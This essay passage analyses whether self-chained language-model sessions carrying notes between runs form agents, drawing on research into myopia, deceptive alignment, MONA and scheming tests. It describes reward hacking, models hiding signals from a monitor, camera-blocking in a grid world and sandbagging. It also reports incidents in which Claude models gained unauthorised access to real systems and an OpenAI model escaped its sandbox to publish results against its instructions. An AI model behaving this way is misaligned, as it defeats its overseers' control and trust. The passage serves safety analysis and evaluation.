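The best place to look for proof that a model's statelessness can keep a system from being an agent would be a design that uses it for that purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without acting in it. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), each of which comes in degrees. Scientist AI would have intelligence but few affordances and no goals.

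It would consist of a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. Each query would have only one correct probability given the world model, so a perfectly trained machine couldn't pick a different answer for the sake of its effects. Real training would only approximate this. The inference machine would also be stateless, with no persistent record of its interactions with the world.

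A language model is stateless too, but Bengio and colleagues don't think this makes it free of goals. Developers typically train a model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly, which gives it preferences between outcomes. Even without such training, software can use a model to pursue a goal by including the goal in the input at every step.

Bengio and colleagues also explain how a user could turn Scientist AI itself into an agent, by writing software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and adds new observations to the next question. The library system works in nearly the same way. To guard against this, they suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI estimate the risk of harm from each question or answer, and that the system withhold the answer if the risk is too high. They also list the absence of persistent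 recurrence, internal or external, among their safeguards. A note that carries one session's output into the next session's input looks like a clear case of external recurrence.

Even people who have tried to build a model that isn't an agent accept that a loop around it could be one. Statelessness is a property of the model, so concluding that the model isn't an agent doesn't settle whether the chain of sessions it schedules is one.

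### Three systems compared

The table applies the main criteria to a single call, a series of person-scheduled sessions with no saved notes, and a self-chained series such as the library system. The model can use tools in both series.

| Criterion | A single call | A human-scheduled series without notes | A self-chained series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation | A request from outside | A person's schedule | After the first session, a timer that the model set |
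| Goal-directedness | Produces one output aimed at a goal in the input | Follows the same instruction each time, and can change its methods within a session | Can also change its methods between sessions and give itself new goals |
| Planning over time | Can describe a plan | Can carry out a plan within a session | Can carry out a plan across sessions |
| Direct action | None | Acts through its tools | Acts through its tools and controls its own timing |
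| Persistence | None | Only what it has changed outside, such as files | Notes, task lists and timers as well |

A single call can't start itself. A fixed schedule removes the need for a new request each time, but nothing the model does today affects whether there is a session tomorrow. In the self-chained series, the model does affect this, because it schedules the next session itself.

For goal-directedness, the move from a call to a session probably matters most. In a single call, the model can propose a bug fix but can't find out whether it worked. In a session, it gets the test results and can try something else if the fix failed. Without notes, though, it may try the same failed fix again the next night. In a self-chained series, it can record the failure, as well as a goal that no person gave it, like removing an unsafe function.

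Planning follows much the same pattern. A call might produce an excellent 60-day plan without carrying out any of it. A session can carry out as much of a plan as fits before it stops. To wait a month between the warning and the removal, the system needs some way to pass the plan from the earlier session to a later one.

The entry for direct action differs because only the two series have a harness that runs the model's tool requests. The self-chained series has one more tool, the timer, which determines how often the model can use the others but doesn't itself change the library.

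The middle column has a little persistence. If a session edits a file or publishes a warning, a later session may find it and continue the work. In the self-chained series, the model also writes records so that later sessions can continue its work.

The comparison is flawed because the two series differ both in who sets the timer and in whether there are notes. If a person schedules the sessions but the model keeps notes, the system can already change its methods between sessions, adopt new goals and follow a month-long plan. If the model sets the timer but keeps no notes, it controls when it runs, but each session starts from the same instruction. Most of what looks like agency in the third column therefore comes from the notes, and the self-set timer mainly explains the change in initiation.

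### What self-waking adds

A program that wakes itself isn't necessarily an agent, as the backup script shows, and an agent doesn't have to wake itself. Suppose the library's owner gives the model one ten-hour session to move the code to a new version of its programming language. The model tries one approach, finds that half the tests fail, undoes the changes and tries another. It scores well on all four of Chan and colleagues' characteristics without setting a timer.

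Still, self-waking changes what happens when people do nothing. A system that needs a request for every session stops if everyone forgets about it, but if the library's owner forgets about the self-chained system, it goes on fixing bugs and publishing versions until somebody stops it. An expiry date partly restores the default of stopping when no one acts.

The combination of self-waking and notes also matters for safety. If the model wakes itself but keeps no notes, the system resembles an alarm clock that rings at irregular times. If it keeps notes but a person starts every session, that person has an occasion to read them. When the model does both, the line about the old function can pass from session 12 to session 57 without anyone seeing it. The system then takes its instructions from its own past output and needs no outside request to take the next step.

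A person who clicks "continue" every morning without reading the note is no better a safeguard than a timer, and Branwen expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. An owner who reads a self-chained system's notes every Friday may supervise it more closely than a bored operator supervises a system started by hand. Still, someone who can stop the plan has to see it in time, and that is easier to miss when the system wakes itself.

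### Testing whether the schedule responds to its effects

So far, "goal-directed" has meant little more than that a system acts as if it had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more exact test, defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

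Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

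and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have done just as well before the change, but it won't adapt.

As a control, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position, then moves the cheese. If the mouse still changes its choice, it can't be doing so because of what the choice achieves.

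The result can depend on what the experimenter counts as the system. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they say a policy produced by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training ends, although the training process is one.

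The library's model also has fixed weights, but that doesn't settle whether it is a tool, because the chain may still adapt. Kenton and colleagues allow that a mouse can learn about a change from repeated trials and that a person can simply hear about it. A language model can receive both kinds of information as text, and the notes can record what happened in earlier trials.

A developer could run the test on the library's timer. Suppose that users usually report serious faults within an hour of a release, and that the model therefore tends to wake after an hour. In some test copies, the developer makes the release server hold each new version for a day before users can install it, so a session after one hour finds no reports. There are three versions of the experiment:

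- The standing instructions mention the delay. If the model now asks to wake after about 25 hours, its choice responds to the effects it expects. A single call could pass this version, because all the information is in the input.
- Nobody mentions the delay, and nothing in the server's logs reveals it. The model can only discover it by noticing that several early sessions found no reports. It needs the notes for this, so a pass is evidence about the chain.
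- The instructions mention the delay, but they also explain that the harness will ignore the requested time and wake the model every 16 hours. If the model still changes its request from one hour to 25, it may only be matching the number to the wording.

If the model adapts in the second version and stops adapting in the control, it chooses the timing for its effects. If it always sets the timer for one hour, the timing is just a habit. The system might still be an agent in other respects, for example if it changes what it publishes when users' needs change.

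The backup script cannot change its own rule for when to wake, so if backups during working hours began to fail, only the programmer could fix the schedule. A slightly better script could try each hour of the night for a week and keep the hour with the fewest failures. That script would pass the test for that one choice, but passing shows only that a system adjusts an action to its effects, not that it has ambitions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts of goal-directed systems require much more than theirs does, including self-awareness and planning.

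### How many agents the test finds

The same method can be used to count agents, by treating decisions that serve the same objective as the decisions of one agent. If the library's wake-up times and releases all adapt to its condition, they count as the decisions of a single agent that lasts for 60 days.

But Kenton and colleagues report that their method can wrongly merge two agents into one, as when a human and a robot both work to satisfy the human's preferences. It would presumably also merge 90 programmers who took turns looking after the library with exactly the same aim. The result is therefore good evidence that the sessions work towards one outcome, but not that they are one thing in any further sense.

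The method also depends on which variables the developer includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic predicts the reward from each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. In their model, the actor's only objective is to follow the advice, and the critic's is to predict accurately. A diagram that treats the critic as the only agent suggests that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward, and they consider this plainly wrong. A diagram that treats both parts as agents is correct, and so is a less detailed one that shows a single agent trying to influence the world and its reward.

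A developer analyzing the library could make a similar mistake. They might say that the model only responds to its input and the scheduler only keeps time, and conclude that nothing in the system tries to influence when users lose the old function. To find that influence, they would have to include what the sessions write for each other in the analysis.

### Services with fixed tasks and budgets

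In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argues for nearly the opposite of Branwen's prediction. According to Branwen's summary, Drexler grants that agency has benefits but expects narrow tools to win out economically anyway. Drexler's alternative to a single general agent is a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. Both predictions have some support. Most products sold as agents still consist largely of ordinary code, as HumanLayer pointed out in its guide, but vendors are letting models choose more of their own timing.

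Drexler's picture suggests a good defence of chained tools. Suppose a company has a model translate its new documents every night and lets it spend at most $5 each time. After 1,000 nights, the company has spent no more than $5,000, and no session has worked towards anything beyond that night's documents. Letting the model choose the hour or keep a list of preferred terms for later sessions makes no real difference. The defender can fairly say that anyone who calls this chain an agent must also call payroll software an agent if it has run every month for 30 years.

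The limits have to apply to the whole chain and come from outside it. The library limits each session to $20 but doesn't limit the number of sessions, and the model's notes can add to the task the company set. The chain could therefore spend far more than the company expected, on work nobody asked for, even if every session stayed within its budget and followed its note correctly.

The company can fix much of this by setting a total budget of $2,000 and an expiry date, and by keeping the task description in a file that the model can't edit. The model could still choose when to wake, but waking more often would no longer give it more money. Claude Code has a similar rule against starting unrelated work in a loop without a set task.

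Even with these limits, the library system is not much like the translation service. "Translate these documents" leaves the model few choices about what to do, while "keep the library in good condition" leaves many, even if nobody changes the instruction. The model could reasonably decide that good condition requires removing features that some users depend on. A budget also limits how much work the system does, but not how much harm that work can cause. A single session costing well under $20 could publish a faulty version to everyone who uses the library.

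## Checking a claim that the system is short-sighted

A budget limits how much work the library system can do, and an expiry date limits how long it can run. The library's developer might also offer the reassurance that the model cares only about its current session, so it has no reason to scheme on behalf of later ones. Researchers use the term "myopia" for this indifference to anything beyond some boundary.

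The fact that a session starts blank is no evidence that the model is myopic, meaning indifferent to what happens after the session ends. Statelessness limits what a model can draw on from the past, but it doesn't determine which future outcomes the model's choices favour. A man with severe amnesia, for example, can still put money aside for his grandchildren.

### Why people want short-sighted systems

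In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger describe deception as a sacrifice of reward now for reward later. Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developers would reject. If it pursues the goal openly during training, further training will probably remove the goal. If it behaves well until they deploy it, it may be able to pursue the goal afterwards. Safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Xu and Hubinger's description suggests that a model that never makes such sacrifices won't deceive anyone in this way.

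In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why developers could detect problems more easily in a short-sighted model. He imagines a model that has learned to follow its curiosity even when this means being harmful or dishonest, but that cares only about the current episode, the stretch of behaviour over which training adds up reward. Given a chance to indulge its curiosity, the model will take it, even if it knows that it will get a negative reward and that training will then change it. Developers can therefore find the problem with an ordinary test, whereas a model that wanted to pursue its curiosity indefinitely might hide it.

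Short-sighted models would also be less likely to hide what they can do. Carlsmith's example is a request to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on its screen. People can easily check whether the banana is there, so a model that seeks reward in this episode has a strong incentive to do its best. A model with longer-term plans might fail on purpose to hide its abilities.

### Steps, episodes and sessions

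Hubinger, in *AI safety via market making*, separates two kinds of myopia. His proposal trains one model to predict what a person will think about a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model supplies arguments and gets a reward each time it moves the person's opinion away from the prediction. If the second model optimizes its total reward, it may release information in tiny pieces to collect a reward for each, but if it optimizes only the current step's reward, it should put all its information into one argument.

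- Under per-step myopia, a model is indifferent to anything after its current step.
- Under per-episode myopia, a model can plan as far ahead as it likes within an episode but is indifferent to anything after it.

Hubinger suspects that per-step myopia is considerably easier to enforce than per-episode myopia. The developer only has to detect whether the model plans over several steps at all. For per-episode myopia, the developer has to determine whether a model that already plans ahead stops planning at the end of the episode, which is hard to tell.

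The library's developer can't easily use the simpler kind of short-sightedness, because fixing a bug may require the model to run a test now so that it can choose the right change twenty calls later. When the developer calls the model short-sighted, they must therefore mean that it plans within a session but gives no weight to what happens afterward. Hubinger considers this kind difficult to check.

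A model can think about the future and still be myopic in this sense. To choose between "a" and "an", a language model has to anticipate the next word, but it does so to get the current word right. It would stop being myopic if it accepted a worse choice now to make later words easier to predict. Similarly, a library session that checks the calendar before announcing a removal date may only be doing its present job properly.

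### Training, preferences and behaviour

"The system is short-sighted" can mean at least three things:

| Claim | What it is about | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded nothing beyond the session | How the vendor calculated reward | The vendor scored the model on runs of several sessions |
| The model cares about nothing beyond the session | What its choices favour | A session gives something up so that a later one does better |
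| The system's behaviour has no long-range direction | What the chain does over time | The chain carries out a plan that spans weeks |

A vendor can establish the claim about training from its own records, but doing so doesn't prove either of the other claims. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and warn that the training may not produce the cognition. They add that nobody has yet described precisely what myopic cognition is.

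A model that cares about nothing beyond its session can still be part of a system with long-range direction. The library example contradicts the claim that the system's behaviour is short-sighted, since the system removed the old function on day 37 because of a decision in session 12. The model may have copied and followed the line in each session only because following the note was part of doing that session's work well.

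### A choice that affects two sessions

Suppose session 20 can write an automated test for a bug that session 21 will have to track down. Writing the test lowers session 20's score by 1 and raises session 21's by 3.

An agent that values only its own session declines because $-1$ is less than 0, but an agent that values the chain accepts because the two sessions total $-1 + 3 = +2$.

Now suppose that a grader reads session 20's work and adds 1.5 points for useful preparation. The agent that values only its own session gets $-1 + 1.5 = +0.5$, so it accepts as well. It still places no value on session 21, but its own score now includes the value the grader places on that session.

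More generally, let $b$ be the grader's bonus and $\delta$ the weight that the agent puts on the next session's score. The agent writes the test if

$$-1 + b + 3\delta > 0$$

Without a bonus, the model accepts only if $\delta$ is more than one third. With a bonus of 1.5, it accepts even if $\delta$ is zero. A model that doesn't care about later sessions may therefore still prepare carefully for them, so a developer can't conclude from the preparation that it cares.

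### Routes to long-range behaviour

The simplest way for the system to acquire a long-term goal is from its notes, as with the plan to remove the old function. A language model can also pick up long-term goals from a character it is imitating. *Non-myopia stories* (2023), a survey of how short-sighted training might fail, gives the example of a model asked to run a business as Elon Musk would. The model could imitate Musk's long-term ambitions.

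Alternatively, the training episode may be longer than a session. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis by an AI safety organisation, defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a transcript. If a model does some work and then reviews it for a separate reward, one transcript contains two episodes. If the vendor gives a single score for work spread over many transcripts, they form one episode. A vendor that trained a model on 60-day library projects, with one score at the end, would therefore be training it to value the whole chain of sessions. The model could care only about the current episode and still accept the $-1$ to get the $+3$.

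An episode can also grow without anyone intending it. Carlsmith describes a model that wants its recorded reward never to change. If developers sometimes edit old rewards, the model has a reason to protect the database indefinitely. Redwood Research notes that it may be unclear to a deployed model what counts as the current episode. If the model treats its whole deployment as one episode, seizing control becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward, because it can take far more actions.

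A model's goals can also generalise beyond the episodes it was trained on. *Non-myopia stories* gives the example of a model that is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. It might learn "collect stamps until 11:59 pm", but "collect stamps" is simpler and earns just as much in training. Carlsmith thinks such goals are more likely if developers train models to pursue long-term results, either through long episodes or through short ones that reward actions for their expected long-term effects. The grader's 1.5 points are a reward for expected long-term effects. They might teach the model either to write whatever the grader scores highly or to pursue good results in session 21.

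The survey illustrates this with a model that adds features to a program. A human judge scores each feature by estimating how many new users it will attract. To predict the score, the model may learn to estimate user growth itself and choose whatever increases it. It would then be selecting actions by their effects on the company's future, even though it was trained on one feature at a time.

A session might also work for later sessions because it treats them as itself. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent $+1$ in the current episode and $-10$ in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. But the agent might reason that its predecessor was almost identical and must have made the same choice. If both press, the agent gets $1 - 10 = -9$, and if neither does, it gets 0. It may then refrain, even though its choice can't affect what its predecessor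 did. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality.

The library's sessions are good candidates for such reasoning because they normally share the same weights and instructions. If every session writes a test for its successor, each one after the first gives up 1 and receives 3. *Non-myopia stories* notes that short-sighted training should discourage this, because a model that declines gets more reward in the current episode. It also notes an exception for a model outside training, where nothing corrects the behaviour. This exception could well apply to a deployed library system whose weights never change.

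Uncertainty about time can have a similar effect. Xu and Hubinger change the example so that pressing the button reduces the payoff of every agent after step 1,000 by 10. An agent that doesn't know its current step will refrain if it thinks the probability $p$ that it is past step 1,000 is more than 10 per cent, since the expected payoff from pressing, $1 - 10p$, is then negative. An easy partial remedy in this case is for the developer to tell each session its number and the date.

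It is uncertain how much weight these routes deserve. The button and the stamp collector are thought experiments, but the library system already follows a written goal.

### Learners that invested in the future anyway

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides experimental evidence that a short-sighted objective can produce far-sighted behaviour. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the kind of inputs a system receives, caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, or it can cause a shift by driving away those who are hard to predict. A chain of sessions causes such a shift whenever one session writes a note that a later session reads.

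In one test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating cost it half a point immediately and gave it a full point at the next step. The rewards were:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting is half a point better in either row. But a learner that always defects gets −0.5 at every step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the learner was meant to defect.

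Learners that used a basic training method did so almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and the system regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, many learners cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The basic method still did not account for the future, but the replacement step favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was paying off.

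Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed without any such replacement. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how this could happen. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly gets −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so its estimates can rate cooperation as highly as defection or higher. The learner cooperated without planning ahead, because its estimates credited the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

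These learners were extremely simple, and the policy in the basic version of the game had only one adjustable number, so we can infer little about language models from the failure rates. But the experiments do show that multiplying future rewards by zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

Something like the replacement step could easily happen with the library. Suppose the vendor trains 20 versions of the model on single sessions, runs each for 60 days, and sells the one that leaves its library in the best condition. Session 20's test counts as $-1$ in training but as $+2$ in that comparison. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers' ordinary tuning could act as a weak form of the same selection, though nobody knows whether it is strong enough to matter.

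Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. Cooperation fell to nearly the original level in most settings, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made readers' interests change faster and further.

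### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A library system that never prepared for later sessions would be of little use. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get useful preparation from short-sighted training. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The team developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a series of actions its developers wouldn't want.

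Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards that follow. At step $i$, with $r_j$ for the reward at step $j$, and leaving out any discount on later rewards, it favours the action that maximises

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

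Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. In the two-session example, ordinary training over both sessions credits session 20 with $-1 + 3$, and MONA credits it with $-1 + 1.5$. The difference matters when session 21's score is misleading. Suppose session 20 could alter how the company checks session 21's work, so that the score rises without any improvement. Ordinary training would reinforce the alteration if it raised the total reward. Under MONA, the alteration would increase session 20's credit only if the overseer approved of it.

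Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a useless test look impressive.

The MONA paper tested its method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on tests it hadn't written.

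The second setting closely resembles a handover between sessions. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

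Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply, but the MONA model's score hardly changed.

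In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in only one box. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but they also helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable.

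How the overseer decides what to approve is crucial. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on whether the copy made the right decision. The hidden signals came back because the writer learned to influence the copy. A vendor could have the same problem if it trained a model to write good notes by checking how well the next session performed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing its results.

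The main follow-up from 2026 is small. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data that the original team had released for a neural-network version of the grid world. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a real developer would have. The results were:

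| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row isn't very reassuring, since the agent rarely did anything useful. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the poor performance to too little training. We still don't know whether learned approval would stay safe in a more competent agent.

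MONA also has limits that better approval wouldn't remove. It doesn't prevent a harmful action that pays off within a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue long schemes for reasons that didn't come from training. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because it can reduce performance. Carlsmith's worry that a model trained on short episodes may still have long-term aims applies here too. The experiments measured whether the models cheated, not whether far-sighted approval had taught them to care about the future.

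### What a defender can still claim

The developer can't claim that a chain of short-sighted sessions will have no long-range direction. They may still be able to claim that no session has an incentive to give up its own reward to benefit later sessions.

That would be worth having, because a session without such an incentive wouldn't deliberately fail a test to hide an ability that session 60 could use. It also wouldn't spend part of its own $20 on a secret way into the company's servers unless that helped with today's work. Many long schemes require early sessions to give something up so that later ones benefit, and these sessions wouldn't do that.

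Short-sightedness offers no protection when preparing for later sessions takes nothing away from the current one. If session 20 can write the test without hurting its own results, an agent that values only its own session is indifferent and may or may not write it. Copying one line into a note takes very little effort, so the plan to remove the old function could pass through 45 sessions without setting back the work of any of them. A harmful plan could be passed on in the same way. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour is different from prohibiting it.

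A written instruction can also lead the model to prepare for later sessions when it has no other incentive to. If training rewarded the model for following instructions, then obeying the note "prepare for session 60" helps it do well in the current session. The developer's claim is strongest for a chain of sessions in which the notes contain facts and unfinished work but none of the model's own goals.

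### Evidence for a particular system

Some of the evidence has to come from the vendor, because the library's developer can't observe how the model was trained. The useful questions are fairly specific:

- Did any reward depend on more than one session, or on work in several transcripts?
- Did graders see what later sessions did with a note before they scored it?
- Did anyone edit rewards after an episode had ended?
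- Did the vendor choose between versions by their results over days or weeks?
- Does the vendor continue to train the model on work it does for customers?

If the answer to all of these is no, training gave the model little direct incentive to invest in later sessions. The developer still has to test what the model values. The two-session example can serve as a test if the developer varies the bonus and the effect on the next session while keeping the cost at 1:

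| Bonus | Effect on the next session | Agent that values only its own session | Agent that values the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | Declines (−1) | Accepts (+2) |
| 1.5 | +3 | Accepts (+0.5) | Accepts (+3.5) |
| 1.5 | −3 | Accepts (+0.5) | Declines (−2.5) |

Both agents accept when there is both a bonus and a benefit, so a developer who tests only that case can't tell the two apart. In each of the other two cases, one agent accepts and the other doesn't.

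The points must influence the model's choices. A deployed model normally receives no reward, so the developer could state in the instructions that an evaluator scores each session separately, or make preparation use computing time that the session needs for its own task. A sensible first check is whether the model responds to its own session's score, because if it ignores that score, declining to prepare is not evidence of how it values the future.

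A model that accepts without a bonus may have reasons other than concern for the chain. If it writes tests out of habit, it will also write one when told in the instructions that session 21 can't use the test. If it is following the note, deleting the relevant line should change its choice. If it treats later sessions as itself, it may prepare less once it learns that a different company's model will take over from session 21.

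*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for scheming in language-model agents, separately varies whether the agent has a goal beyond its immediate task, how much pressure it is under to pursue that goal, how detailed a hint it gets, and how much of its behaviour is monitored. Runs without a long-term goal or hints measure what the agent tends to do by itself, while runs with them measure what it can do. The library's developer needs both kinds of run, because a model that never sacrifices anything when its note is empty may do so readily once the note contains a long-term goal.

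The developer can also use the check from the loan experiment to look for hidden signals between sessions. They would run session 20 with two versions of one fact that it sees but is not supposed to pass on, then compare what session 21 does with each note over several runs. If session 21 behaves differently although neither note mentions the fact, their wording is passing it on.

These tests are least reliable for the most concerning models, because a far-sighted model that recognises a test could decline to prepare in order to look short-sighted. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model an opportunity to misbehave in an isolated setting, and warns that the model may not believe the offer. Training a model to pass such tests makes this problem worse, because the model may simply learn to distrust them. A developer should therefore keep the tests out of training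 and give more weight to a failure than to a pass.

The developer also needs to run many trials. If the model makes no sacrifice for later sessions in 300 independent trials, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate of 1 per cent, there is about a 60 per cent chance that the model will make such a sacrifice in at least one of 90 sessions. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent, the developer would need more than 5,000 trials with no sacrifices. The trials would also have to resemble the chain's actual sessions, including the notes that have built up by day 60.

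## Choosing the session or the chain as the unit of safety analysis

Even 5,000 clean trials would test only single sessions, while the library's owner is affected by the results of all 90 sessions. Anyone judging such a system has to choose a unit of analysis, which is what they will test, monitor, count and limit.

### What a session offers a tester

A session has a clear start and end, so two auditors assigned session 57 will agree on what they are examining. It is less clear where a chain starts and ends. If somebody restores the note from day 20 a year after the project ended, it would be reasonable to say either that the old chain has resumed or that a new one has begun.

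The harness also logs each session as one transcript, which people can go back to once they know what to look for. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases it found in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

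A session is also easy to repeat. The developer can supply the same note and the same bug report 1,000 times and count how often something goes wrong. A chain may take 60 days to run, and two copies will soon face different situations because their early choices differ.

Finally, a session gives people a good place to intervene. The library system can't publish a broken version without a tool request in some session, and the harness can refuse that request. One could therefore argue that session-level safety is enough. If no session would publish a harmful version, whatever its note contained, then no chain of sessions would either.

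The argument is valid, but "whatever its note contained" is a very demanding condition. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible notes and will probably use short, tidy ones. The argument also covers only harms that a session can cause by itself.

### What adds up across sessions

Suppose the owner lets a session remove any function that fewer than 1 per cent of users need, and thirty sessions each remove one. A reviewer who checks each session separately could reasonably approve every removal, because each one follows the rule. Together, though, the removals may break the programs of nearly 30 per cent of users.

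Errors can also persist in the notes. Suppose the model misreads a test report in session 8 and writes that the installer needs no more testing. In session 9 it has no transcript to check this against, so it copies the line, and it does the same in later sessions. In session 40 it changes the installer and skips the test. The log of session 40 shows only that the model followed its notes, so a reviewer has to go back 32 sessions to find the mistake.

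Commitments also outlast the session in which they were made. In session 12, the model told users that the function would stay until day 37. If it removed the function early in session 30 because the note no longer included the date, the fault would be the mismatch between the two sessions. Session 12 would look fine by itself, and session 30 might look like a sensible response to an unsafe function.

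### Ninety sessions at one in a thousand

Suppose that each session has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious failure, such as publishing a version that deletes users' data. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in 90 sessions is

$$1 - 0.999^{90} \approx 0.086$$

or about 8.6 per cent. An owner who would accept a risk of one in a thousand might well refuse one in twelve.

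Because the model controls the timer, it also controls this figure. At one session a week, the chain would have 9 sessions and a risk of 0.9 per cent. At one an hour, it would have 1,440 sessions and a risk of 76 per cent, although no individual session would be more dangerous.

However, sessions that share notes aren't independent, because what one session writes can change the risk in all the later ones. The true figure could be lower or higher than 8.6 per cent, as these invented cases show:

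| What the notes do | Chance of at least one serious failure |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the risk, so the sessions are independent | 8.6% |
| In 1 chain out of 100, the note has a dangerous line from the start, which makes the risk 10% per session; the other chains have no risk | 1.0% |
| Session 10 records a near miss, and the warning halves the risk in the other 80 sessions | 4.9% |
| Each handover has a 1% chance of losing a safety limit, and without the limit the risk is 5% per session | 54% |

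With the dangerous line, the average risk per session is still 0.1 per cent, but the failures are concentrated in a few chains. Those chains are almost certain to fail, probably several times. A chain can therefore be unlikely to fail at all, but likely to fail repeatedly once something has gone wrong.

If the risk per session averages 0.1 per cent, the chance of a failure in 90 sessions can't exceed 90 times that, or 9 per cent, however the sessions influence each other. With the lost limit, the chance reaches 54 per cent because the risk is 0.1 per cent only while the note still contains the limit. A developer who tested sessions with a fresh note would have measured 0.1 per cent correctly but badly underestimated the chain's risk. Readers of a per-session failure rate therefore need to know which notes the tested sessions started from.

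Testing whole chains avoids this problem and needs hardly any more sessions. To be 95 per cent confident that the per-session risk is below 0.1 per cent, a developer needs about 3,000 separate sessions without a failure. To be equally confident that the risk over a whole chain is below 8.6 per cent, they need 34 chains without a failure, or 3,060 sessions. The result for chains holds whether or not the sessions within each chain are independent. Testing chains is harder mainly because the developer has to simulate 60 days of bug reports and user complaints, and because a failed chain takes longer to diagnose than a failed session.

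### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why OpenAI widened its unit of safety analysis. The company had given a limited number of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, but paused access after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had not captured. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

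In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and six later record entries cite it, effects that ending the session could not undo.

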